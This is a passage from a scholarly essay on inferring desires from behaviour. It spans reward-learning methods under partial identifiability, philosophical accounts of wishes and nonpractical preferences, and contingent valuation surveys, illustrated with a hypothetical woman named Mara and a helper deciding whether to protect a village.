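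Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop this approach for inferred rewards in general. They measure how much loss the ambiguity could cause, whereas ambiguity tolerance gives only a yes or no. For each possible decision, they find the largest loss under any reward function that fits the data, then choose the decision for which this loss is smallest. They call the remaining loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for that purpose. For the helper's decision, Mara's behaviour has an uninformativeness of 5 with the narrower range and 17.8 with the wider one.

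One example of the method uses an invented driver, Alice, who gets different rewards for passing balls, squares and triangles on a road. The method estimates how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. Six pieces of information about her preferences leave every answer from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. The method returns the midpoint, 0.2, which cannot be wrong by more than 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward function consistent with that information could give an answer that is wrong by as much as 1.64. The true answer is 0.39. But because the range includes both negative and positive numbers, the information is not enough to tell which way Alice prefers to steer.

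The helper can use the midpoint in the same way. With $w$ between 0 and 10, the net gain from acting lies between −5 and 17.8, and the midpoint is 6.4. With only two options, acting minimises the largest regret whenever the midpoint is positive.

The rule's result still depends on how the range of $w$ is chosen. Without limits on $w$, both actions could lead to unlimited regret. With limits of $-c$ and $c$, the midpoint is always −5, so the helper never acts, however large $c$ is. Researchers often limit rewards to between −1 and 1 for convenience, and that choice alone would keep the helper from acting. If the helper assumes instead that Mara doesn't want the village destroyed, the range runs from 0 to $c$, and acting is better whenever $c$ is above 4.39. This assumption seems better than a symmetric range, since few people want distant villages destroyed. But it is what Armstrong and Mindermann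 call a normative assumption, and Mara's behaviour does not support it.

### Averaging the possible rewards

Worst-case rules can be too cautious, because a very unlikely reward function counts as much as a plausible one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, minimise average regret instead. This is equivalent to planning with the average of the candidate rewards, because the value of a fixed plan is linear in the rewards. The helper needs only the average of $w$ and should act if that average is above 2.20.

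The result depends on how much weight each candidate gets. Lazzati and Metelli prove that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely can make some policies more probable than others before anyone has observed anything. They adjust the set of rewards to remove this bias and show that, for a softmax chooser who can reach every state, the average reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, apart from harmless rescaling.

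For Mara, this again gives −0.31 for work and −1.31 for rest, whether or not the village stands. The average of $w$ is 0 because rewards in the set that favour the village cancel out those that oppose it. The helper again does nothing, although the method seems to assume very little about what Mara wants.

Their method for perfectly optimal choosers can make a helper's preferences depend on when the observer watched. It gives 1 to each action the observer saw and 0 to the other actions in the same state. In states the observer never saw, it divides 1 equally among the actions. Suppose Mara has two possible actions each year and always works, and the observer watches her only while the village stands. Each of those years scores 1, and each year without the village scores 0.5. A helper using these numbers would protect the village if it could do so without giving anything up. If the observer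 had watched her only after the village vanished, the helper would prefer it gone.

In simulations, Lazzati and Metelli moved the learner to a grid where each movement command had the opposite effect. The learner tended to repeat the original chooser's actions. That is a sensible default when a machine has no other information, but a helper cannot repeat Mara's actions when she never faced the decision.

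### Learning rewards that transfer

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) also try to transfer rewards to new environments more accurately. Their observer has watched experts in one environment and has to plan for another. They first remove the ambiguity with a version of the economists' convention, which sets the average reward in each state to a number $g(s)$. In Mara's case, choosing $g(s)$ for years with and without the village amounts to choosing $w$. The researchers say that their paper is "not about resolving all reward ambiguities".

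Hao and colleagues address errors that come from limited data. If an observer estimates the reward first and then plans with it, any error in the estimate carries over into the plan. Their method estimates the reward and plans jointly, which cancels most of the direct effect of that error. They tested it on a simulator of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, using "no treatment" as the reference action. When expert data were scarce, the joint method cut the average squared error in the estimated value of patients' states from 83.38 to 6.739. Treatment decisions improved much less, with regret falling only from 0.171 to 0.168. Better estimates of value therefore don't always lead to much better decisions, and neither result shows that the convention of using "no treatment" as the reference was right.

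Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose which environment to watch the expert in. This suits, for example, a robotics laboratory where changing an object's weight is easy but paying a skilled operator to demonstrate a task is expensive. The observer first watches the expert in each available environment, then repeatedly chooses the one expected to give the most new information. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

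Villin and colleagues measure information by how much the chooser's policy would change if the reward changed slightly in a given direction. If the policy would not change, no number of demonstrations in that environment can help. After $n$ rounds, the error across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. In other environments, a further error may remain that no amount of data from the available ones can remove. If Mara has no influence over the village in any available environment, the helper's uncertainty about $w$ is an error of this kind. If even one environment includes a fund, the method gives the helper a reason to watch her there.

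### Asking or holding back

The helper only needs to know whether $w$ is above 2.20. The simplest way to find out may be to describe the protection to Mara and let her decide whether to pay the 5. Her decision would show whether $w$ is above 2.20 if she understood the offer and had no other reason to accept or refuse it.

Asking is worth more when the helper knows less. Suppose all values of $w$ between 0 and 10 are equally likely. Acting at once gains 6.4 on average, while learning $w$ first and acting only if it is high enough gains 6.9, so an answer is worth about 0.5. If all values between −10 and 10 are equally likely, a helper who cannot ask should hold back and gain nothing. One who learns $w$ first gains 3.5 on average, so the answer is worth that much. A helper who wanted to minimise the largest regret would value an answer much more, at up to 5 with the narrower range and 17.8 with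 the wider one.

Permanently refusing to act is not neutral, because it treats Mara exactly as if $w$ were known to be below 2.20. If the helper instead waits a year and then learns $w$, the largest possible regret is about 2.6, when $w$ is 10 and the village goes without protection for that year. This is less than the 5 that Mara might lose if the helper acted at once, so waiting is the more cautious choice if an answer will come within the year.

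Mara's executor cannot ask her what she wanted, and waiting will not help unless other evidence turns up. If the estate has to pay to protect the village, the executor must also decide how much weight to give her other wishes, such as having her quartet played. Her behaviour may have shown how much she would give up for those performances. An executor who followed only the desires Mara had been able to act on would then spend everything on the quartet, even if she had cared more about the village.

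## Whether a desire that no choice could show is still a desire

Mara behaves the same way whether her father's forgiveness is worth 10 a year to her, nothing, or minus 10. One conclusion is that she has a definite attitude to it that the observer cannot see. Another is that there is no further fact about her attitude, and the three reward functions are different ways of writing the same description of her.

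The theorems do not decide between these conclusions, because they show only which reward functions fit the same choices. Some differences between such functions are just differences of notation. Saying that work and rest are worth 3 and 2 to Mara is equivalent to saying they are worth 13 and 12, just as 0°C and 32°F are the same temperature. How much she values forgiveness might also be only a matter of notation, or it might be a fact about her that happens not to affect what she does.

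### Wanting as choosing

The view that preferences are just choices is most familiar from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on what people buy at different prices, without assuming any measure of satisfaction behind their purchases. Schwarz explains in *Objects of revealed preference* that, on this view, a person prefers X to Y if she is disposed to choose X when Y is available. If her dispositions are consistent enough, a utility function can summarise them, but it leaves out any wish that could never affect a choice.

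Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argued that when economists say someone maximises utility, they are describing her choices and making no claim about her mind, so brain scans cannot refute the claim. This is a view about what economics needs. An economist who wants to predict what Mara will buy can ignore her wish about her father, but Mara may still have the wish.

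The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe tied wanting to action. In *Intention* (1957), she wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and that someone who does nothing towards getting a thing does not want it in the sense that interested her. But she set wishing and hoping aside, so Mara's attitude to her father could still be a wish or a hope.

In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker offers a more ambitious account, meant to cover desire in general. He proposed that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This explains why Mara's letters to the ministry express a desire for the village to survive even though nobody reads them. But she also believes that nothing she does can affect whether her father forgave her. If that belief is true, none of her actions tends to bring about or prevent his forgiveness.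 Taken literally, Stalnaker's definition therefore makes her indifferent to whether he forgave her, whatever she feels.

The theorems do not support this result. They show that no behaviour could distinguish the three reward functions, but it doesn't follow that nothing does. By Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem, behaviour alone does not determine any desire. Anyone who concludes that Mara has no attitude to forgiveness because her behaviour doesn't determine one would also have to conclude that she doesn't want dinner.

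Schwarz describes a related difficulty with ordinary choices. Someone who takes an apple and leaves a banana may prefer apples, but she may also want to leave the banana for a friend, or like taking whatever is on the left. She may even care that it is a Monday afternoon in Paris. If the observer includes all this in the description of what she chose, the same option never comes up twice, and the observer cannot build a ranking. Economists usually solve the problem by assuming that people care only about the goods they receive. This produces a definite utility function, but it rules out desires about the village and the forgiveness from the start.

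The philosopher Daniel Hausman points out that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A person who prefers apples may take the banana because she thinks the apple is wax. In his best-known example, Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice does not show that he would prefer death to a life with her. An observer therefore needs facts about a person's mind to infer even her preference for apples. Someone who accepts the use of such facts there needs a further reason to reject it when the desire concerns forgiveness.

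### Wishes that lead to no choice

Aristotle distinguished wish from choice in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. People choose only what they think they could bring about themselves, but they can wish for anything, including immortality or victory for a particular athlete. Nobody chooses to have sacked Troy, he said, because nobody deliberates about the past. He counted wish as a kind of desire, so he would not have doubted that Mara wants to have been forgiven just because she cannot choose it.

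Timothy Schroeder's work on theories of desire gives more extreme examples, such as wanting never to have been born or wanting pi to be a rational number. The second desire is easier to understand in a mathematician who has spent ten years on a proof that fails because pi is irrational. She may be bitterly disappointed, though there is nothing she could even try to do about it.

These people have most of what usually goes with wanting something. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, lists four typical features of desires and preferences. They dispose people to act, they cause pleasure when people imagine them fulfilled and displeasure when people imagine them frustrated, they direct attention to related things, and these effects grow stronger when people see or imagine such things. Mara cannot act to secure her father's forgiveness, but she may have the other three features. The thought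 of it comforts her, she notices stories about fathers and daughters, and a photograph of him makes both effects stronger.

Fanciullo also argues that people cannot prefer one thing to another if they feel nothing about anything connected with either. Most people have no such feelings about the facts that 2 + 2 = 4 and 3 + 3 = 6, but the disappointed mathematician does have them about pi. We can therefore distinguish her from someone who is indifferent by what they feel, without mentioning anything either of them could do to make pi rational.

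Hausman's examples of preferences that people do not act on are less extreme. Fanciullo discusses one in which Jill drinks water with dinner, although she prefers wine, because she promised her husband she would stay sober. We could also say she prefers water, given her promise. Hausman calls the preference for wine "overall", because it is based on most of what matters to her, and the preference for water "total", because it is based on everything that matters to her. Fanciullo thinks Heathwood's two senses of desire explain the difference better. Wine attracts Jill, so her preference for it is genuine, whereas her preference for water is behavioural.

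Jill's case shows only that a particular choice can fail to express a preference. She would drink the wine on an evening when she had made no promise, so her preference for it could show in another choice. But the distinction between the two senses of "desire" does help with Mara, whose wish about her father is a desire only in the sense of attraction. People who disagree about whether she "really" wants it may therefore disagree only about how to use the word.

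Galen Strawson tried to show that the disagreement is about more than the word "desire". In *Mental Reality* (1994), he imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who care deeply about the local weather. They think, feel, hope for sunshine and are disappointed when it rains, but they cannot behave in any way and have no dispositions to do so. If such creatures are possible, desires can exist without any tendency to act.

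Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that Strawson's story of the Weather Watchers defeats the idea that a disposition to act is the core of wanting. He is less convinced by Strawson's own suggestion that wanting is essentially connected with pleasure and displeasure, because he finds little argument for it. An opponent can also reject the story itself, since Strawson stipulates that the Weather Watchers have desires. The opponent might say that creatures who could never act on anything would have sensations but no real wants.

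Mara's case does not require us to settle this. She acts on many of her desires, as when she cooks dinner, composes or signs a will. Even if only creatures who can act have desires, she could still have a desire that she cannot act on. Denying that she wants to have been forgiven requires the much stronger claim that every desire must come with its own disposition to act.

### What she would do if she could

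A defender of that stronger claim can reply that Mara would act if she believed she could. She can be disposed to protect a village even if she never gets the chance, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. On this view, we should ask what she would do if she believed she could bring about the outcome she wants, as well as what she would do given her present beliefs.

This reply works well for the village. A leaflet could convince Mara that a gift would help to protect it without otherwise changing her character or her view of the world. She would then be willing to give something up if she wants the village to survive, but not otherwise. So even someone who defines desire by action can accept that she either wants the village to survive or does not, and that the lack of a fund is the only reason the observer cannot tell which.

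No leaflet would be enough in the case of her father's forgiveness. Mara would have to believe in something like a prayer that God took into account years before she said it, or a machine that changes history. Her choice may depend on which of these we imagine, since she might think it humble to pray but monstrous to use the machine. In that case the reply implies two different answers to how much she wants to have been forgiven, and it is hard to see why either should be the right one.

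The imagined power may also change the thing she wants. Suppose that forgiveness is worth 100 to Mara if her father gave it freely, but only 20 if she caused it by pressing a button. She thinks it 50 per cent likely that he forgave her anyway. Pressing the button makes a difference only if he did not, so it is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 to her. It would be worth the same to a woman who valued forgiveness at 20 however it came about. An observer who measured Mara's desire by this imagined choice would therefore put it at 20, a fifth of its real strength. If forgiveness that she had caused were worth nothing to her, she would not press the button.

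Being able to affect an outcome can also give someone a new motive. A person who discovered that she could save a distant village might feel obliged to do so even if she had never cared about it, as Jill feels obliged to keep her promise. People also wish for things they would refuse to bring about. Mara might hope that a rival's opera fails but never consider sabotaging it, so she has the hope even though she would not act on it if she could.

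Some economists use a similar method for ordinary choices. Fanciullo explains that they assume people have latent preferences, which people would follow if they were perfectly rational. Fanciullo objects that a perfectly rational version of someone might have such different interests that the actual person would not care about getting what the rational one wanted. The same worry applies to an imagined Mara who can alter the past. Living with that power would change anyone's view of regret and forgiveness, so her choices may be poor evidence of what the actual Mara wants.

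Desires about mathematical facts raise a further problem. On the standard theory of conditionals, which Stalnaker helped to develop, any statement about what would happen if something impossible were the case is automatically true. So it is true both that a mathematician disappointed that pi is irrational would make it rational if she could, and that she would refuse. We can avoid this by asking what she would do if she *believed* she could, because people can believe impossible things. But someone who believed she could change the value of pi would be so confused about pi that we might doubt whether she still wanted the same thing.

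The reply succeeds for the village because something about Mara now, before any fund exists, explains what she would do if there were one. The same kind of thing could be true of her attitude to her father even if no imagined choice would reveal it. An observer can therefore use the test of possible influence to judge whether choices could reveal a desire, but not whether the desire exists.

### Preferences between things nobody could choose between

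Nobody could offer Mara a choice between a past in which her father forgave her and one in which he did not. But the philosopher John Broome shows that even the theory of ordinary choice depends on preferences between such alternatives, so the theory cannot be simplified by leaving them out.

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses "Humean", after David Hume, for someone who believes that no preference is irrational by itself, even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's little finger. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. For example, if you prefer A to B and B to C, it is irrational to prefer C to A. Economists call this requirement transitivity and rely on it when they turn choices into a utility function.

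Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs Broome's argument through his example of Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering. He seems to prefer each option to the next in a circle. He explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he had turned down the mountains, but not if he had turned down Rome. If we treat these as two different ways of staying at home, his preferences form a consistent ranking:

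home (having turned down Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (having turned down the mountains).

The difficulty is that anyone could defend any set of choices this way. If the description of each option includes what else was on offer, Maurice's three choices involve six different options, each of which appears only once. Transitivity applies only when the same option appears in at least two comparisons, so it could never rule out any set of choices. Schwarz's observer faces the same difficulty with the apple and the banana.

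We can again test Maurice's preferences for transitivity only if we know how he compares the two ways of staying at home. If he is indifferent between them, and between the corresponding versions of the other options, his preferences are circular after all. But he could never choose between staying at home having turned down Rome and staying at home having turned down the mountains, because each option is defined partly by what else is on offer. Broome calls a preference practical if the person could choose between the things it compares. Maurice's preference between the two ways of staying at home is nonpractical, and so is Mara's preference about the past.

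Broome suggests that rationality requires people to be indifferent between two such options unless they differ in a way that justifies a preference. A Humean cannot accept this requirement, because it would make a particular preference irrational by itself. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean must allow any pattern of practical preferences, and so cannot remain moderate.

Whether Maurice's choices are consistent depends on a preference that no choice of his could express, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that only choices make preferences real. If there is no fact about that preference, there is no fact about whether he is consistent, and economists lose the requirement that allowed them to infer a utility function from his choices.

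If a nonpractical preference is not a disposition to choose, we still need to explain what it is. Broome answers that people determine such preferences by judging which alternative is better. This fits his view in *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991) that a rational person desires things to a degree equal to their expected goodness. In *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006), he treats a preference as a sort of comparative desire, but finds it hard to distinguish reasoning with preferences from reasoning with beliefs about what is better.

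This may be right about what a perfectly rational person would want, but it seems too simple as an account of what Mara wants. She can hope that her rival's opera failed without judging that the world would be better for it. She can also want her father to have remembered the quarrel and forgiven her, even if she judges that it would have been better if he had forgotten it entirely. One could go further than Broome and take decision theory to be about goodness instead of preference, an option described in a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*. But knowing how good it was that her father forgave her would not be enough to know whether she wanted him to.

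Fanciullo cites an argument by John Pollock that suggests nonpractical preferences could come from more basic desires instead. There are more comparisons between possible situations than particles in the universe, so people could not store each one separately, but a few hundred basic desires could generate them all. For example, 300 yes-or-no features can combine in about $10^{90}$ ways, but 600 numbers are enough to value every combination if each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Maurice's dislike of looking like a coward would then determine how he compares the two ways of staying at home, and it could show in other choices, such as whether he speaks up at meetings.

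An observer could similarly watch what Mara gives up to be forgiven by living friends. That would be useful evidence if she cares about forgiveness in general. But her desire may concern her father in particular, and then nothing she does for her friends would show how strong it is.

James Dreier defends the moderate Humean by asking about nonpractical preferences. On his view, Maurice is rational if he would prefer staying at home having turned down Rome to going mountaineering, and cares which trip he turned down to stay at home. If he simply failed to notice that his preferences were circular, he is irrational. This view allows people to have unusual preferences without making transitivity an empty requirement, but it makes Maurice's rationality depend on a preference that nobody could ever observe.

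Mamou replies that passing Dreier's test is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because going to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. She loves skiing and prefers it to any way of staying at home, so she fails the test. Yet her choices make as much sense as Maurice's, because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home is, for her, a different option from going when she couldn't. Dreier could ask about every such comparison, but Mamou thinks it implausible that people must check them all to count as rational. We first need to know which features of the options a person cares about.

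Mamou's reply to Broome starts from the same point. Decision theory takes a description of the options as given and assumes that it includes everything relevant to the chooser. When a textbook describes bets on the colour of a ball only by the money they pay, for instance, the assumption is that nobody enjoys the colours for their own sake. Maurice's choices are inconsistent if he cares only about his destination, but not if he also cares about looking cowardly. Mamou argues that moderate Humeanism, like decision theory, does not determine which description is right, so Broome is wrong to blame Humeans for failing to restrict the descriptions.

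This may rescue the moderate Humean, though Mamou admits that someone could still attack Humeanism at the earlier stage, when we decide how to describe the options. He suspects that a theory of that stage would need a new basic attitude of caring about features, in addition to belief and desire. So he avoids Broome's conclusion by relying on more facts about Maurice's mind, which gives no support to the idea that choices are all there is to preference.

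### Ranking the past as news

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory that allowed preferences about the past from the beginning. In Leonard Savage's older theory, beliefs concern states of the world, such as whether it rains, and desires concern outcomes, whose worth must not depend on the state in which they occur. Mara's father's forgiveness would be a state, so she could have beliefs about it but no desires. In Jeffrey's theory, as Mamou explains, beliefs, desires and choices all concern propositions, so Mara can believe or doubt that her father forgave her, and can also want it to be true.

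Jeffrey suggested thinking of the ranking as one of news. Mara ranks one proposition above another if she would welcome the news that it is true more than the news that the other is. If the propositions $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are the different ways in which $p$ could be true, the desirability of $p$ is their average, weighted by how likely each is if $p$ is true:

$$\operatorname{Des}(p)=\sum_i \operatorname{Des}(p_i)\,P(p_i\mid p).$$

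Suppose again that Mara thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her father forgave her, and an 80 per cent chance if he kept her photograph. Working every year is worth 30 to her, resting every year is worth 20, and she is almost certain that she will work. The table shows how desirable five propositions are to her, to the nearest whole number, if forgiveness is worth a total of 100, 0 or minus 100 to her.

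| Proposition | Forgiveness worth 100 | Forgiveness worth 0 | Forgiveness worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her father forgave her | 130 | 30 | −70 |
| He kept her photograph | 110 | 30 | −50 |
| She works every year | 80 | 30 | −20 |
| She rests every year | 70 | 20 | −30 |
| He did not forgive her | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The three columns describe women with very different attitudes to the past. But Mara can only make true the propositions about work and rest, and the difference between those two is 10 in every column. Her choices reveal how she ranks the things she can bring about, and we have to learn the rest of her ranking from something else. Jeffrey also used desirability to evaluate actions, which leads to the evidential way of choosing. But one can accept his ranking of propositions without advising anyone to act for the sake of good news.

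The comparison with news is only a way of picturing the ranking. Mara might want it to be true that the village will survive and that she will never hear of it again. Nobody could give her that as news, because telling her would make it false. Jeffrey's theory still gives the proposition a desirability, because the formula depends on how things would be if the proposition were true, not on what it would be like to find out.

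A complete ranking would tell the observer something that choices could not, namely whether Mara prefers a past in which she was forgiven. It still might not fix the numbers. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that when desirabilities have an upper and a lower limit, different combinations of probability and desirability produce exactly the same ranking. If we set the scale so that learning nothing is worth 0, one alternative has the form

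$$P'(p)=P(p)\,\big(1+c\operatorname{Des}(p)\big),\qquad \operatorname{Des}'(p)=\frac{\operatorname{Des}(p)}{1+c\operatorname{Des}(p)},$$

where $c$ is small enough to keep $1+c\operatorname{Des}(p)$ positive for every proposition.

On this scale, if forgiveness is worth 100 to Mara and she thinks it as likely as not, the news that her father forgave her is worth 50 and the news that he did not is worth −50. In the alternative with $c = 0.004$, forgiveness is 60 per cent likely, news of it is worth about 41.7, and news of the opposite is worth −62.5. Both versions rank every proposition in the same order. In both, she wants to have been forgiven, but they differ in how confident she is that she was and in how much better forgiveness would be than the opposite.

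## Evidence other than observed choices

If an observer cannot tell from Mara's choices how much she wants her father to have forgiven her, the observer could ask her, infer it from other things she values, guess from what similar people want, or watch how she reacts to news. These methods can provide evidence of desires that choices do not reveal, but each needs its own assumption to connect the evidence with the desire.

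Of the alternatives to observing choices, asking people directly has been tested the longest, because governments and courts wanted to know how much people care about places and animals they will never see.

### Why purchases do not reveal existence value

Economists distinguish the use value of a place, which people get from going there, from its existence value, which they place on its being there at all. What people spend on travelling to a marsh is evidence of its use value. Herriges, Kling and Phaneuf (2000), in *What's the Use?*, explain why no purchase is evidence of its existence value. Let $x$ be the things a person buys and $q$ the condition of the marsh, which she cannot control. Her utility is

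$$F\big(u(x,q),\,q\big),$$

where $F$ increases with its first argument. The function $u$ covers every way in which the marsh affects what she gets from her purchases, and the second $q$ represents its existence value. Since $q$ is fixed when she goes shopping, whatever makes $u$ as large as possible also makes $F$ as large as possible. Two people with the same $u$ therefore buy the same things at every price, even if one of them would be heartbroken to lose the marsh and the other would not care.

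Suppose each visit costs Mara 3. When the marsh is clean, her first visit of the year is worth 8 to her, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 2, so she goes three times and gains 5 + 3 + 1 = 9. When it is polluted, the first visit is worth 4 and the second 2, so she goes once and gains 1. An observer can infer that she gains 8 more from visiting when the marsh is clean. But she would make the same visits if a clean marsh were also worth 50 to her for its own sake, or minus 50. The marsh's condition is an exogenous variable, like the survival of the village.

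Economists who treat 8 as the whole value of a clean marsh usually assume weak complementarity, which Karl-Göran Mäler introduced in 1974. It means that people who do not use a place do not care about its condition. If the price of a visit rose to 9, Mara would stop going, and the assumption implies that she would then be indifferent to pollution there. This may be reasonable for a car park, but if Mara will never visit a village again, it sets the value she places on the village's survival to zero before anyone has collected data.

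Nobody can test the assumption by watching visitors. According to the abstract of the published version of *What's the Use?*, even ordinary estimates of use value depend on a restriction of this kind, which is often intuitive but untestable. *Implications of a Weaker Form of Complementarity* shows that a weaker assumption gives an upper limit on what people would pay, even when a good has existence value.

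### The Exxon Valdez survey

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Jerry Hausman and two other economists put the loss from cancelled recreation there at about $4 million. The State of Alaska paid for a survey to find out what the spill had cost everybody else. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes how the survey used contingent valuation, which means asking people what they would pay for something that isn't sold in any market.

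The researchers spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then questioned 1,043 people across the United States in person. They used almost half of each 40-minute interview to explain the damage and a plan to prevent another such spill by having ships escort the tankers. They then asked whether the respondent would vote for the plan if it cost the household a one-off tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, depending on the version of the questionnaire. They asked again at a higher price if the respondent said yes, or at a lower price if the respondent said no.

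The researchers estimated from the answers that the median household would pay about $30. Multiplying this by the number of English-speaking households gave a total of $2.8 billion. The mean was higher because some people would pay a great deal. From the same answers, a method that assumes nothing about how willingness to pay is distributed gives a mean of at least $53.60 and a total of at least $4.87 billion. A fitted curve that allows for people who would pay nothing gives a total of $7.19 billion, more than twice the total based on the median.

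These figures measure existence value only if people were voting on the outcome the interviewer described, and for no other reason. About 18 per cent volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay. They would pay much less than otherwise similar people, but not necessarily because they cared less about Alaska. Adjusting for this effect raises the median to $37. People who doubted that the escort ships would work would also pay less, as Mara would give less to a fund she distrusted. A third of respondents thought they were at least somewhat likely to visit Alaska, so part of what they would pay may have been for a future holiday.

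### Whether people answered the question

Exxon sponsored a conference whose overall conclusion was that contingent valuation surveys are unreliable. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) then asked six experts to judge the method. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993), Arrow, Solow and colleagues wrote that there appear to be "neither obvious nor even subtle behavioral trails" from which to learn existence values. Researchers therefore cannot check survey answers about these values against what people ordinarily do.

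Researchers can partly overcome this problem by giving people an artificial opportunity to pay. In Norway, people said they would pay significantly more to join an environmental organisation than they paid when they had the chance. In Montana, researchers asked some people whether they would give money to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawn, and offered others a real chance to give. More people were willing to give when the gift was hypothetical, but the amounts were similar in both groups.

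Another doubt comes from a study in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers what they would pay to prevent migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. Some heard that 2,000 birds were at risk, others 20,000 or 200,000, but the average answer was about the same in all three groups. Critics concluded that the answers reflected the good feeling of giving, or "warm glow", rather than any value people placed on the birds.

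The questionnaires also told people that these deaths were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Someone who cares about the species more than about individual birds could reasonably treat all three as small. Carson (2012) reports in *Contingent Valuation* that Michael Hanemann later repeated the study and found that people would pay considerably more when 10 per cent of the population was at risk than when 1 per cent was. So the original shoppers may have cared about the outcome but measured it differently from the researchers. If Mara cared only whether the village was still there, an observer who counted its houses would make the same mistake.

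In *Contingent Valuation*, Diamond and Hausman (1994) set a stricter test by requiring that the answers add up. Suppose Mara would pay 10 to protect one village and, having paid for that, another 7 to protect a second. She should be willing to pay 17 to protect both at once. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed such tests, and concluded that the method was unsuitable for assessing damages or comparing costs and benefits.

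Carson, who also led the Exxon Valdez survey, replies that the test is hard to apply because people have to imagine that they already have one of the goods and have paid for it. He adds that students failed it even when the goods were coffee and pizza. That result answers the charge that surveys are unusually bad, but it doesn't make their numbers more accurate. If preferences fail the test even for pizza, an observer has less reason to expect any method to find a single figure for how much somebody wants a village to survive.

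Surveys have done better on the simpler question of whether people would pay more for more of something. Carson found 30 comparisons in which they would. In two large surveys, one about deposits of the pesticide DDT off Los Angeles and one about the Kakadu Conservation Zone in Australia, people would pay almost twice as much for the larger programme. *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?* (1996) reports the first survey that followed the panel's guidelines and included a formal test of this kind. Such results are good evidence that people attend to the outcome, but weaker evidence of how much they would pay, since answers that were all three times too high would also pass the test.

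The panel concluded that surveys that met strict conditions could be "the starting point" for a court's assessment of damages, though hypothetical questions tend to produce answers that are too high. Arrow and colleagues also noted that market researchers find surveys better at estimating relative demand than absolute demand. For the same reason, if Mara says she cares more about the village than about the marsh, an observer could rely more on that ranking than on any figure she gives for either.

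### Surveys that respondents think will count

An honest answer can be in a person's interest even if she thinks it will have very little effect. Suppose a programme would be worth $v$ to her and would cost her $D$ in tax. She thinks that a yes from her, compared with a no, raises the chance that the government adopts the programme by $\varepsilon$. Saying yes is then worth

$$\varepsilon\,(v-D)$$

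to her. However small $\varepsilon$ is, this is positive exactly when $v$ is greater than $D$. She does best to say yes if the programme is worth its price to her and no if it isn't.

Carson argues that a survey answer is as good as a vote under conditions he and Theodore Groves worked out in 2007. The survey must ask a single yes-or-no question, the government must be able to make people pay if it adopts the programme, and the answer must not affect what the government offers later.

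If $\varepsilon$ is 0, she loses nothing, whatever she says. In many laboratory studies, researchers tell people repeatedly that their answers will have no effect, then compare those answers with what other people really pay. In a review of such studies, the median ratio of hypothetical to real payment was 1.35. Questions about voluntary gifts have another flaw, because someone who wants a programme has reason to promise money to encourage the fund-raisers, then let others pay. This could explain the results from Norway and Montana even if everyone knew what they wanted.

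Carson also reports 616 comparisons, from 83 studies, between survey answers and estimates based on behaviour. On average, the survey figure was 0.89 times the behaviour-based one. The comparisons were possible only because behaviour reveals something about how people value goods like fishing sites and clean air near their homes. To rely on surveys about places people will never see, one still has to assume that people who answer accurately about places they use also answer accurately about those they will never see.

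A survey that counts works because it gives people influence. If Mara thinks her vote might help protect the village, she no longer regards its survival as exogenous, and her answer is informative for the same reason as her answer to the fund-raiser. The method therefore helps with desires that already pass the test of possible influence. No researcher could credibly tell Mara that her answer might affect whether her father forgave her. For that desire, $\varepsilon$ is 0, and an observer has to rely on her honesty and self-knowledge.

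Mara has little reason to lie, but she may not have a figure to report. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values rather than having them ready-made. If Mara says she would give up 50 to have been forgiven, she may have settled on that number only when asked, much as a lawyer's question can prompt a client to leave money to charity. If she has been thinking about her father for years, the question is less likely to have created the wish itself.

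Carson's last defence of surveys is that, without them, governments usually treat existence value as zero. This is a fair point about policy, and it applies to Mara too. An observer who ignores what she says because it cannot be checked will often fall back on an algorithm's default, which is usually that she does not care.

### Inferring one value from another

People often know what others want without having asked them or seen them choose. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom de Font-Reaulx has never met but who surely does not want a scorpion in his bedroom. We know this because we know that he wants to be healthy and that scorpions sting. De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should likewise infer some of a person's values from others.

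The value of an outcome $o$ is the value it has for its own sake, $r(o)$, plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

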